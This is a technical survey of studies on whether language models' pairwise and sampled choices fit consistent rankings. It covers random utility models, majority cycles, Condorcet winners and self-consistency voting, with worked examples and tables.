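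For up to five options, checking every triple is enough to tell whether some mixture of rankings fits the pairwise probabilities. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* relied on this in a study where people chose 15 times between each pair of five items. With more options, a set of probabilities can pass the check on every triple and still fit no mixture. For seven options, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, therefore listed all 5,040 possible rankings and used a linear program to search for weights on them that reproduce all 21 pairwise probabilities.

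### One utility scale for 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for a single ordering. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of them. They sampled each prompt ten times, showed the outcomes in both orders and averaged the results. Then they fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome its own mean utility and variance. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a preference cycle fell steeply with scale, to below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately as models grew.

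These results show that one ranking predicts most majority choices, but the samples may not have come from a single ranking. The accuracy score counts only which option had the majority, so a mixture of rankings with a transitive majority relation could score just as well. The outcomes also differ enormously in importance, so near-ties, where cycles are most likely, were probably rare among the random triples.

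Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four sets of outcomes. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% over the 28 fits and never fell below 88.9%. But in three of the four sets, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in some group, so part of the accuracy may come from models picking the larger number. They then tested whether the fitted utilities affect other behavior. Models wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the text won. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, while texts written under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. A ranking that fits forced choices this well may therefore predict little about what models do in other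 tasks.

Indifference between options complicates the fits. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. They conclude that always answering "A" amounts to indifference. Averaging the two orders turns it into a 50–50 choice, which clearly improved the fit in many models.

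Indifference over a range of prices can look like several orderings. Suppose a model splits 50–50 between a car and $3,000, and also between the car and $3,500, but always takes $3,500 over $3,000. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to take $3,500 over the car every time, so no single ordering with equal noise fits these choices. A mixture fits them exactly if half of its rankings place the car above both sums and half place it below both. But the model may have neither ranking and simply have no preference between the car and any sum in that range.

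### Up to five orderings

Chawla and colleagues tested the single-ordering explanation. They used repeated samples to estimate the choice probabilities among 50 items in each task, then measured how far p(A,C) fell short of the strong floor on average. They also fitted a model in which p(A,B) depends only on the gap between the two options' average win rates, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, when asked which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

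They conclude that no single ordering can explain the data under any independent, identically distributed noise. This conclusion doesn't cover the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model gives each outcome its own spread of noise. It has to meet only the moderate floor, so falling short of the strong floor doesn't refute it. The average win rates are also only a proxy for the hidden scores, and they work best when the scores are close together.

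To estimate how many orderings the data call for, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and its own share of coin-toss answers. If the orderings have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the effective number of orderings is

e^(−Σ w ln w),

which equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five orderings share it equally.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Isotope half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
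|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Four of the 28 fits converged poorly, and the method became less reliable in tests on synthetic data containing five orderings, so the highest estimates of the number of orderings are rough. Still, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

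The eight entries of 1.00 are hard to explain as mixtures, because the fit found just one ordering there, although the earlier test had rejected a single ordering with equal noise for the same choices. OLMo 3's choices about half-lives had one of the largest shortfalls from the strong floor of any model and task. If the fit finds only one ordering, a mixture of several can't explain those violations, but unequal noise or cues peculiar to certain pairs might.

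A second ordering may reflect a factual error rather than a second set of values. Two of DeepSeek-R1's orderings of US cities by population place Denver third, while the ordering with the most weight places it 41st out of 50. Denver is 19th in the country, so the disagreement looks like an error about one fact. The orderings for the moral dilemmas are easier to interpret as values, at least for people, whose answers Chawla and colleagues analysed in the same way. Among people's answers, an ordering with 59% of the weight favours sparing children and pregnant women, and another with 26% favours sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4's only ordering also favours sparing children and pregnant women. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the inferred orderings correspond to anything in the models' reasoning or internal activity.

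### Moral trade-offs at the first token

Wasson and colleagues applied the exact test to larger models. They used one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The descriptions came in six blocks, from the most to the least severe, each with one violation per principle. They asked each model which of two violations was morally worse, with reasoning switched off, and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from its first token instead of drawing samples. Five models, six blocks and two presentation orders gave 60 choice sets of 21 probabilities each.

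They compared every choice set with three standards. The first is a weak ordering, a ranking that the model follows with probability at least ½ on every pair. The second is a decisive ordering, which raises that threshold to 0.9. The third is a mixture of any of the 5,040 rankings. Each model had 12 choice sets, and the last column shows the result after averaging all 12.

| Model | Weak ordering | Decisive ordering | Mixture | Mixture, after averaging |
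|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | No |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 | – |

The 36 is far above chance, although Wasson and colleagues present it as a sign of partial and unstable structure. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of pairwise winners among seven options are transitive, so probabilities drawn at random would yield a weak ordering about 0.24% of the time, compared with the 60% observed.

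The mixture standard is especially hard to meet for models that choose confidently. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.99, a mixture requires p(A,C) to be at least 0.98, so one pair with a weaker preference is enough to fail the standard. No mixture fits Llama 4's one decisive set, even though the model followed the same ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

Presentation order had a large effect. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, reversing it changed the ranking or which triples broke transitivity. In Grok's fourth block, physical care fell from first place to sixth.

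### A ranking that pooling creates

Averaged over blocks and orders, the choices of four of the five models fit both a weak ordering and a mixture. All four averages rank violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, much as most people do. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact. Each of Gemini's 12 choice sets fails the mixture test, but their average passes. The averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate rankings, but GPT-5.2's matches its ranking in the fourth block.

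If the choice probabilities from each presentation order fit a mixture of orderings, so does their average, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. The average can also fit when the separate sets do not. Suppose p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 in one presentation order, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in the other. Neither set fits a mixture, but their average, 0.5 on every pair, fits one exactly.

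Averaging may or may not preserve a majority ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of values for A over B, B over C and A over C. The first set, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, yields the ranking ABC, and the second, 0.2, 0.9 and 0, yields BCA. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

An averaged ranking accurately reports how the model leans across the whole collection of questions, but it shouldn't be treated as a ranking that the model applies each time. There may be good reason for a model's ranking to vary with the specific violations. Here the average may also reflect the severity of the examples rather than the importance of the principles, because people had rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation in every block.

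### Why the two studies disagree

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several orderings often describes a model's choices better than a single ordering does. Wasson and colleagues found that 47 of 60 choice sets fit no mixture of orderings. The studies used different models and items, but their results probably differ mainly because they defined success differently. Chawla and colleagues counted a mixture as successful if it predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did, while Wasson and colleagues required it to reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly. A mixture that predicts choices better than a single ordering may still not be accurate enough to meet the second standard.

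The noise terms in Chawla and colleagues' fits don't make their mixtures more permissive, because a Bradley–Terry model and a fair coin are both averages over strict rankings. Any probabilities that their model can produce would therefore pass Wasson and colleagues' test. Pooling matters more, because the mixture model takes no account of wording or order, both of which Chawla and colleagues held fixed when they checked for a single ordering. Some of the orderings they found with it could therefore be products of averaging over eight prompt conditions.

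The source of the randomness also differs. A model that reasons before answering first samples a chain of reasoning, and different chains could lead to different rankings. This would help explain the high numbers for DeepSeek-R1, but not those for Qwen 2.5, which answers directly. When a model answers with its first token, the prompt fixes the probabilities before any sampling, so a mixture of rankings can only be a convenient summary of them. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would add transitive structure to the choices they studied.

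These papers also use the term "random utility model" in different senses. The last column of the table shows how low p(A,C) can go under each sense when p(A,B) = 0.8 and p(B,C) = 0.6.

| Work | Meaning of "random utility model" | Floor for p(A,C) |
|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | Fixed scores plus independent noise with the same distribution for every option | 0.8 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Independent, normally distributed utilities, each with its own spread | 0.6 |
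| Wasson and colleagues | Utilities with any joint distribution, which amounts to any mixture of orderings | 0.4 |

Chawla and colleagues reject all random utility models, but the mixture they propose instead is a random utility model as Wasson and colleagues use the term.

### Contradictions on clear questions

If ambiguity and indifference cause much of the variation, it should shrink on questions that leave little room for either. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with either high stakes or a clear-cut answer. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours. Models could answer freely, so a model that always replied that it had no preference would count as consistent. The researchers drew 20 samples per question, and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted these into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They calculated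 the effective number of positions with the same entropy formula used for the effective number of orderings.

The 16 standard models, which ranged from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged an entropy of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 samples took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models further trained on a narrow set of examples were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took one position throughout. The insecure-code version had also lost 16 points on a mathematics test, so some of its inconsistency may come from lost ability, though other narrowly trained models contradicted themselves without that loss.

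The standard models' low scores fit the view that ambiguity and indifference account for part of the inconsistency other studies report. The scores don't prove it, because Graham and colleagues had no independent check that their questions were free of either. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions on which a model "should" be consistent tend to be the ones developers train it to answer consistently.

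A low score also doesn't rule out cycles, because the study compares repeated answers to one question and never compares three options with one another. The chooser that ranks gambles by prize or by chance, depending on the gap, gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. It would therefore average exactly one position per question, even though its choices would form a cycle.

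## How likely majority cycles are among samples of one model

The best-known estimate is that majority votes over three options form a cycle a little under 9% of the time. It assumes that voters rank the options completely at random, which is rarely true of a language model's samples. With enough samples from one model, some prompts produce a cycle almost every time and the rest almost never.

### Voters who rank at random

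The standard calculation, called impartial culture, gives each voter a ranking drawn uniformly from all possible rankings. Three voters ranking three options have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations. A cycle requires one voter each for ABC, BCA and CAB, or one each for their reversals. Each trio can occur in six arrangements, so 12 of the 216 combinations form a cycle, which is 5.6%. With more voters the figure rises towards a limit of 8.8%, or exactly

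¼ − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3).

The ¼ is the rate at which three independent coin tosses would form a cycle. Harrison-Trainor (2020) explains in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* that the rate for whole rankings is lower because every ballot is free of cycles. A voter who puts A above B puts A above C two times out of three, so an option that wins one vote tends to win the other too. Asking about each pair in a separate call removes this correlation. If the model is equally likely to pick either option in every pair, the majority votes form a cycle 25% of the time, for any odd number of samples.

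The figures in this table grow with the number of options because each extra option adds triples that might form a cycle. They are based on probabilities from Harrison-Trainor.

| Options | No Condorcet winner, 3 voters | No Condorcet winner, in the limit | A cycle anywhere, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 47% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% | – |

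With four or more options, one option can beat all the others while there is a cycle among the rest, so the values in the last column are higher than those in the column before it.

### Few samples and many options

A judge model might rank a hundred candidate answers only three times. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a cycle is then very likely. Their voters are people ranking a model's responses, but the theorem covers any source of rankings that meets its assumptions. For a fixed number of voters, at least three, and n options,

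P(some cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Every voter must have a strict ranking of all the options, and the voters must draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. That distribution can be uniform or follow the Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down and picks each next option with probability proportional to a fixed weight. In the Luce model, all the weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds as the list grows, and the constants depend on those bounds and on the number of voters.

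For three voters with uniform rankings, we can get a bound of this kind by splitting the options into groups of three. The orders within different groups are independent, and each group has a 1-in-18 chance of a cycle. A hundred options make 33 groups, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15%. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least about 85%, and the true figure is higher because triples that span different groups can also form cycles.

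This does not mean the underlying preferences are cyclic. The Luce model gives the same pairwise probabilities as Bradley–Terry, so a vote over enough samples recovers the ranking by weight. But a longer list packs more options into the same range of weights, and three samples can't separate all the near-ties. For a fixed list with no two weights equal, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

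A system that returns only one answer can tolerate a cycle among the losing options, but there may be no Condorcet winner for it to return. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that with three uniformly random rankings of n options, the chance of a Condorcet winner is close to 2.78/√n when n is large, or about a quarter with 100 options. The chance is lowest when every ranking follows the same circular list and is equally likely to start at any point on it. With three samples and 100 options, such rankings yield a Condorcet winner only 3% of the time, even though 99% of them place any given option above the next one on the circle.

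### Many samples from one distribution

Samples from separate calls with the same prompt are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the majority relation settles as samples accumulate. *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) shows that, for three options, slight systematic departures from equally likely rankings are enough to send the probability of a cycle to zero or, less typically, to one as the number of rankings grows. List calls impartial culture, the case where all rankings are equally likely, a "rather unstable limiting case".

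The table compares uniform rankings with two models that produce only ABC, BCA and CAB. One gives ABC 52% of the weight and the other gives it 48%, and both split the rest equally between BCA and CAB.

| Samples | Uniform rankings | ABC has 52% | ABC has 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 18% | 19% |
| 11 | 8.0% | 39% | 47% |
| 101 | 8.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 1,001 | 8.8% | 10% | 90% |
| 10,001 | 8.8% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

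When ABC has 52%, the chance of a cycle rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) uses weights of this kind to show that, for any fixed number of samples, the chance can come arbitrarily close to one half even though more samples would eventually remove the cycle. A cycle in a vote over few samples is therefore weak evidence of a cycle in the model. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman) examines how often a vote in a sample matches the population's majority preferences. Roughly a third of the time, a vote over 101 samples from either model in the table gives the wrong answer about whether that model has a cycle.

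The first column stays near 8.8% only because every pair is exactly tied. Tsetlin and colleagues prove that if the underlying majority preferences over three options are transitive, with ties counted as indifference, the chance of a cycle in a very large sample is zero unless all three pairs are tied. In that case the chance is at most 8.8%, and it can be lower. For example, a model split evenly between ABC and CBA is tied on every pair, but the majority ranking from an odd number of its samples is always one of those two, so a cycle never occurs. The classical 8.8% figure applies to a model that spreads its samples evenly over all the rankings.

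For one model, it makes more sense to ask what share of the possible distributions are cyclic. When Liu and colleagues drew weights for the six rankings at random, giving every combination of weights the same chance, about 6% formed a cycle (the exact share is 1/16). There is no evidence that real prompts are spread out in the same way, but if they were, about one in 16 would give a cycle whenever the program drew enough samples, and the rest would not.

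### Which mixtures produce a cycle

In a mixture of noise-free orderings, an ordering with more than half the weight determines the majority relation, because its samples alone are enough to win every pair. With noise, such an ordering can lose a pair. If it has 55% of the weight but its samples follow it on a given pair only 85% of the time, they give it only about 47% of the votes on that pair, and it can lose if all the other samples oppose it.

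When no ordering has a majority, whether a cycle forms depends on how the orderings combine. ABC, BCA and CAB form a cycle whenever each has less than half the weight, as in the last column of the table. Fitted mixtures suggest that this could happen in practice. Chawla and colleagues found nearly five effective orderings in DeepSeek-R1's moral choices, so none has close to half the weight.

List credits Nicholas Miller with a complete test for majority cycles among three options. After each ranking is cancelled one for one against its exact reverse, a cycle exists exactly when the remaining rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverses of all three, and each makes up less than half of what remains. The earlier mixture had 4 samples of ABC, 5 of BAC, 3 of BCA and 8 of CAB. BAC is the reverse of CAB, so five of each cancel, leaving 4 ABC, 3 BCA and 3 CAB. Each is less than half of the remaining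 ten, so the majority relation is a cycle.

### Samples that share a prompt and a training run

Separate calls to a model are independent once the prompt, the weights and the sampling settings are fixed, so the calculations above apply. The samples still look correlated. If nine out of ten put A first, one would expect the eleventh to do the same, because the earlier samples provide information about the distribution, even though they don't affect the next draw. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) point to a general version of this idea, de Finetti's theorem, in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*. Roughly, if the order of the voters carries no information, one can treat their preferences as independent given some hidden variable.

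Shared training therefore doesn't stop the vote from settling. It does mean that the thousandth sample comes from the same distribution as the first, so extra samples can't break up a cycle that is already in that distribution. (On factual questions, it also means that the samples can share an error.)

The samples are no longer independent if one call's prompt includes answers from another, as in a debate or a long conversation. If the program picks a prompt wording at random for each call, the samples are still independent, but the vote converges to the average over all the wordings, which may be cyclic even if no single wording produces a cycle.

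### Preferences that rule out cycles

Suppose a company asks a model how widely to release a software update. The options, from cautious to bold, are to hold it back (H), try it on 1% of users (T), release it to a larger part of them (P) or release it to everyone (E). Five samples give these rankings:

| Sample | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | H T P E |
| 2 | T H P E |
| 3 | P T E H |
| 4 | P E T H |
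| 5 | E P T H |

Each ranking meets Black's condition, usually called single-peakedness, that options get worse on either side of a favourite. The favourites in order are H, T, P, P and E, so the median is P. Every sample whose favourite is P or bolder prefers P to any more cautious option, and every sample whose favourite is P or more cautious prefers P to any bolder one. Both groups are majorities, so P beats every other option. The rankings are still single-peaked after P is removed, so repeating the argument gives second place, then third, and the full ranking is P T E H.

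An all-or-nothing view breaks the pattern. A sample might rank releasing the update to everyone (E) first, releasing it to no one (H) second and running a trial (T) last, on the grounds that a trial has the drawbacks of both. If a cautious sample ranks the options HTE and a bolder one ranks them TEH, the three rankings produce a cycle in which majorities prefer H to T, T to E and E to H.

Amartya Sen found a weaker condition, called value restriction, which requires that any three options include one that no sample ranks best, one that no sample ranks worst, or one that no sample ranks in the middle. Majority voting gives a ranking when this condition holds, the samples' rankings are strict, and the number of samples is odd. Single-peaked preferences meet the condition because, of any three options on the scale, the one in between is never ranked worst.

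In practice, there may also often be an option that no sample ranks in the middle of three. For example, some samples may treat declining a request as the only acceptable response, while others treat it as the worst. Declining then either wins both of its majority votes against the alternatives or loses both, so it can't be part of a cycle. In the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which do produce a cycle, each option comes first, second and last once.

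A few stray samples will usually violate these conditions, but the majority relation can still be transitive. In simulations from 1969, Richard Niemi found that a transitive result became more likely as the share of single-peaked rankings rose (discussed in Feld and Grofman 1986, *Partial single-peakedness*). If 90% of a model's samples are single-peaked, the other 10% can't reverse the majority on any pair that the 90% decide by more than about 56 to 44.

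The Mallows model doesn't exclude any rankings. It scatters them around a central ranking r₀ and gives a ranking r the probability

P(r) = γ · e^(−ρ·d(r, r₀)),

where d is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other, ρ sets how tightly the rankings cluster, and γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the central ranking is ABC and each extra swap halves the probability. Then ABC has a probability of 38%, BAC and ACB have 19% each, BCA and CAB have 9.5% each, and CBA has 4.8%. This makes p(A,B) and p(B,C) 67% and p(A,C) 76%, so the majority relation is ABC even though most samples don't follow it exactly. Three samples still form a cycle 3.1% of the time, but the chance goes to zero as the vote grows. Caizergues and colleagues note that with many voters the central ranking's favourite almost always becomes the Condorcet winner.

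### Decisions on a scale and decisions between criteria

Preferences over prices, alert thresholds, doses and budgets are plausibly single-peaked. Discussion may also lead voters to judge a question on one scale. Factual rankings with independent errors, such as ranking cities by population, are more likely to resemble the Mallows model.

Majority cycles are most likely when a choice involves several criteria, especially if there is no agreed way to trade one against another. Suppose three software patches rank ABC for speed, BCA for readability and CAB for safety. If each sample gives priority to one criterion, and each criterion gets priority in fewer than half the samples, majorities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Specifying in the prompt which criterion comes first could remove this cycle, but drawing more samples would not.

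Preferences on more than one dimension don't usually produce such symmetry. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) summarises simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters had preferences based on a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. The paper also cites a review of 37 empirical studies of human voting, which concluded that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how one model's samples divide, because people in an electorate have many different histories and interests.

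### Condorcet winners in model choices

Little direct evidence exists on whether models' choices have Condorcet winners. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These attributes make eight profiles and 28 pairs. Each model judged all the pairs in random order in each of 30 separate runs, with the history of its earlier answers kept within a run.

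Every model had a Condorcet winner, and it was always the young, healthy patient who rarely drank. This patient has the better value on all three attributes, so any model that weights them in the expected direction will choose that patient. Only nine of the 28 pairs require a trade-off between attributes. In the rest, one patient is at least as good as the other on every attribute. Only two of the 56 possible triples consist entirely of trade-off pairs, so the study had little chance of finding a set of options without a winner.

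The middle of the rankings is more informative. Dickerson and colleagues ranked the profiles by average win rate and by the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with the pairwise votes. The two methods gave different orders for some models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a young, healthy, frequent drinker ranked above an old, rare drinker with cancer by win rate, but below them by Kemeny–Young. This doesn't prove there was a cycle, because the two methods can disagree even when the majority relation is transitive.

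Several models also chose almost lexicographically, with one attribute settling the choice before any other counted. Both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 favoured the patient who drank less often. A fixed lexicographic rule always gives a ranking, so it cannot produce a cycle. In another experiment in the same paper, with 14 pairs of patients, only 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's answers went against its own majority choice, compared with 17% for people. A mixture of orderings can produce a three-way cycle only if this dissent averages at least one-third across the three pairs, far more than the models showed. However, a model that used different cues for different pairs could still produce a cycle without any dissent.

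Results were much less orderly for trade-offs between moral principles, where 24 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 choice sets had no majority ranking. But a cycle can occur among options that all lose to a Condorcet winner, so we can't tell from this count how many sets had no winning option.

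## Taking the most frequent answer

Most systems ask the model the whole question several times and return the most frequent answer, without comparing options in pairs. This plurality vote is the same as a majority vote when there are two possible answers, but with three or more, the leading answer may have well under half of the samples. It may even be the answer that would come last in most samples if the model were asked to rank them all.

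### Sampling chains and counting answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for questions that a model answers by reasoning in text. It has four steps:

1. The program prompts the model with a few worked examples that reason before they answer, then adds the question.
2. It samples many outputs, at a temperature high enough for the reasoning to vary.
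3. It extracts the final answer from each output, for example the number after "The answer is".
4. It counts the answers and returns the most frequent one.

The method aims at the answer with the highest total probability over all the chains of reasoning that lead to it. For a question x, a chain r and an answer a, that total is

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r, a | x).

No program can list every chain, but the share of samples that end in a given answer estimates the total probability of the chains that lead to it. Suppose one chain has a probability of 0.3 and ends in 12, while seven others have a probability of 0.1 each and end in 18. The most likely chain gives 12, but 18 is the more likely answer, with a probability of 70% against 30%. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also distinguishes likely chains from likely answers, and notes that methods which boost the most probable complete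 outputs favour particular pairings of reasoning and answer.

Wang, Wei and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and compared the vote with a single output generated by always choosing the most likely token. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the vote raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, but UL2-20B's only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability of its reasoning chain, adjusted for length, made almost no difference for PaLM (74.1%), because the model gave its chains similar probabilities. Averaging the weights for each answer instead of summing them cut accuracy to 22.1%, since an answer that occurs once can then outrank one that occurs thirty times.

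Voting helps stronger models less. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that drawing 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on 250 factual questions, or one more correct answer. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 98% to 99.6%. Loo considers this too small a gain for fifteen times the computation, though it removed four-fifths of the remaining errors. Another model chose the final answer in these experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about voting.

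Voting is still a standard method, and in principle any reasoning model can use it without extra training (*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, 2026). But it is no longer the strongest way to use parallel samples. In *HeavySkill* (2026), having a model read several chains and then work out a final answer frequently beat voting. A likely reason, given in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), is that voting discards correct steps in chains whose final answer is wrong.

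### How fast the vote settles

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. Score each sample +1 if it gives the first, −1 if it gives the second and 0 otherwise. The second answer can draw level or overtake only if the total score S of n samples is zero or less. For any t > 0,

P(S ≤ 0) ≤ E[e^(−tS)] = (1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁e^(−t) + p₂e^t)ⁿ.

The right-hand side is smallest when e^t = √(p₁/p₂). Writing g for √p₁ − √p₂, this gives

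P(S ≤ 0) ≤ (1 − g²)ⁿ ≤ e^(−ng²).

*Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, 2025) proves a bound with the same exponential rate for any number of rival answers and a correction that vanishes as n grows. Earlier bounds became useless when a model could give infinitely many different answers. This proof avoids the problem by grouping the rare answers together.

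The table shows how many samples bring the bound down to 5%, counting only the runner-up.

| p₁ | p₂ | g | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 75 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 149 |
| 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 300 |

The first two rows have the same lead of 20 points, but the second needs twice as many samples. The difference between the two answers' counts fluctuates less when fewer samples fall on either answer.

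The average error across a benchmark falls much more slowly than the error on any one question. After n samples, the vote is mostly settled on questions where g is well above 1/√n, but still close to a coin toss where g is well below it. If the values of g are spread fairly evenly near zero, the share of unsettled questions is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the average error, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Feng and colleagues prove this power law for broad families of simulated benchmarks and observe power laws in real models on free-response questions.

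"Error" here means missing the model's most likely answer, which may itself be wrong. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates the two problems. If an answer has probability p, the expected squared error of its vote share, as an estimate of whether it is correct, is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. More samples shrink only the first term.

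### Spending samples where they matter

Taking a fixed number of samples per question is wasteful, because some questions need three and others need hundreds. Adaptive self-consistency checks the vote count after every sample. If the two leading answers have n₁ and n₂ votes, it starts from a uniform prior, calculates the probability that the second answer is the more likely one, and stops when this falls below a threshold. With a 5% threshold, it stops at 4–0, where the probability is 3%, but continues at 8–4, where the probability is still 13%.

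Small samples make a model look more consistent than it is. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) analyses the obvious way to estimate how often a fresh sample would disagree with the model's most likely answer, which is to use the share of observed samples in the minority. This estimate is biased downwards. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, three samples will on average show 25% in the minority, when the true figure is 50%.

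Feng and colleagues show that even a program that knows every g in advance should give no samples to the closest questions, those with g² below a cutoff, because the same samples would remove more error elsewhere. The best plan gives the most samples to questions with g² at about 2.7 times the cutoff and only a few to clear questions. When the values of g are spread evenly near zero, this plan makes the average error fall roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

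In practice, g isn't known beforehand, so their method, Blend-ASC, estimates confidence as it goes and always samples the question that currently looks least settled. At temperature 0.8, it matched the accuracy of 64 samples per question with 6.8 times fewer samples on average. At temperature 1.0, it needed about three times fewer. These tests covered only questions on which the model's most likely answer was correct. The method in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses the model's confidence in each response, and reduced the computation for GSM8K by about 70% with a small Gemma model.

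### A winner that loses every head-to-head vote

All of this helps a system find the most frequent answer sooner. Whether that answer would also win pairwise votes is a separate matter. Suppose seven samples would rank three options like this:

| Samples | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | A B C |
| 2 | B C A |
| 2 | C B A |

A has three first places and B and C have two each, so a plurality vote returns A. But the four samples that chose B or C all rank A last, so A loses head-to-head to both B and C by 4–3. B also beats C by 5–2, which makes B the Condorcet winner.

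An answer with more than half of the samples can't lose this way. Below one half, the counts aren't enough to tell whether there is a problem. If the supporters of B and C had ranked A second, the first-place counts would be the same, but A would win both of its pairwise votes 5–2.

Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, use a pair of examples like these to argue that voting overlooks comparisons between answers. Ordinary samples contain no rankings, so they substitute a confidence score for each chain, usually calculated from its token probabilities. For two answers u and v, they compare every chain that ends in u with every chain that ends in v, and take the share of comparisons that u wins minus the share it loses. They then average these results over all the rivals of u, giving more weight to rivals with more votes. The average, s(u), lies between −1 and 1, and the final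 score is

score(u) = votes(u) · e^(s(u)).

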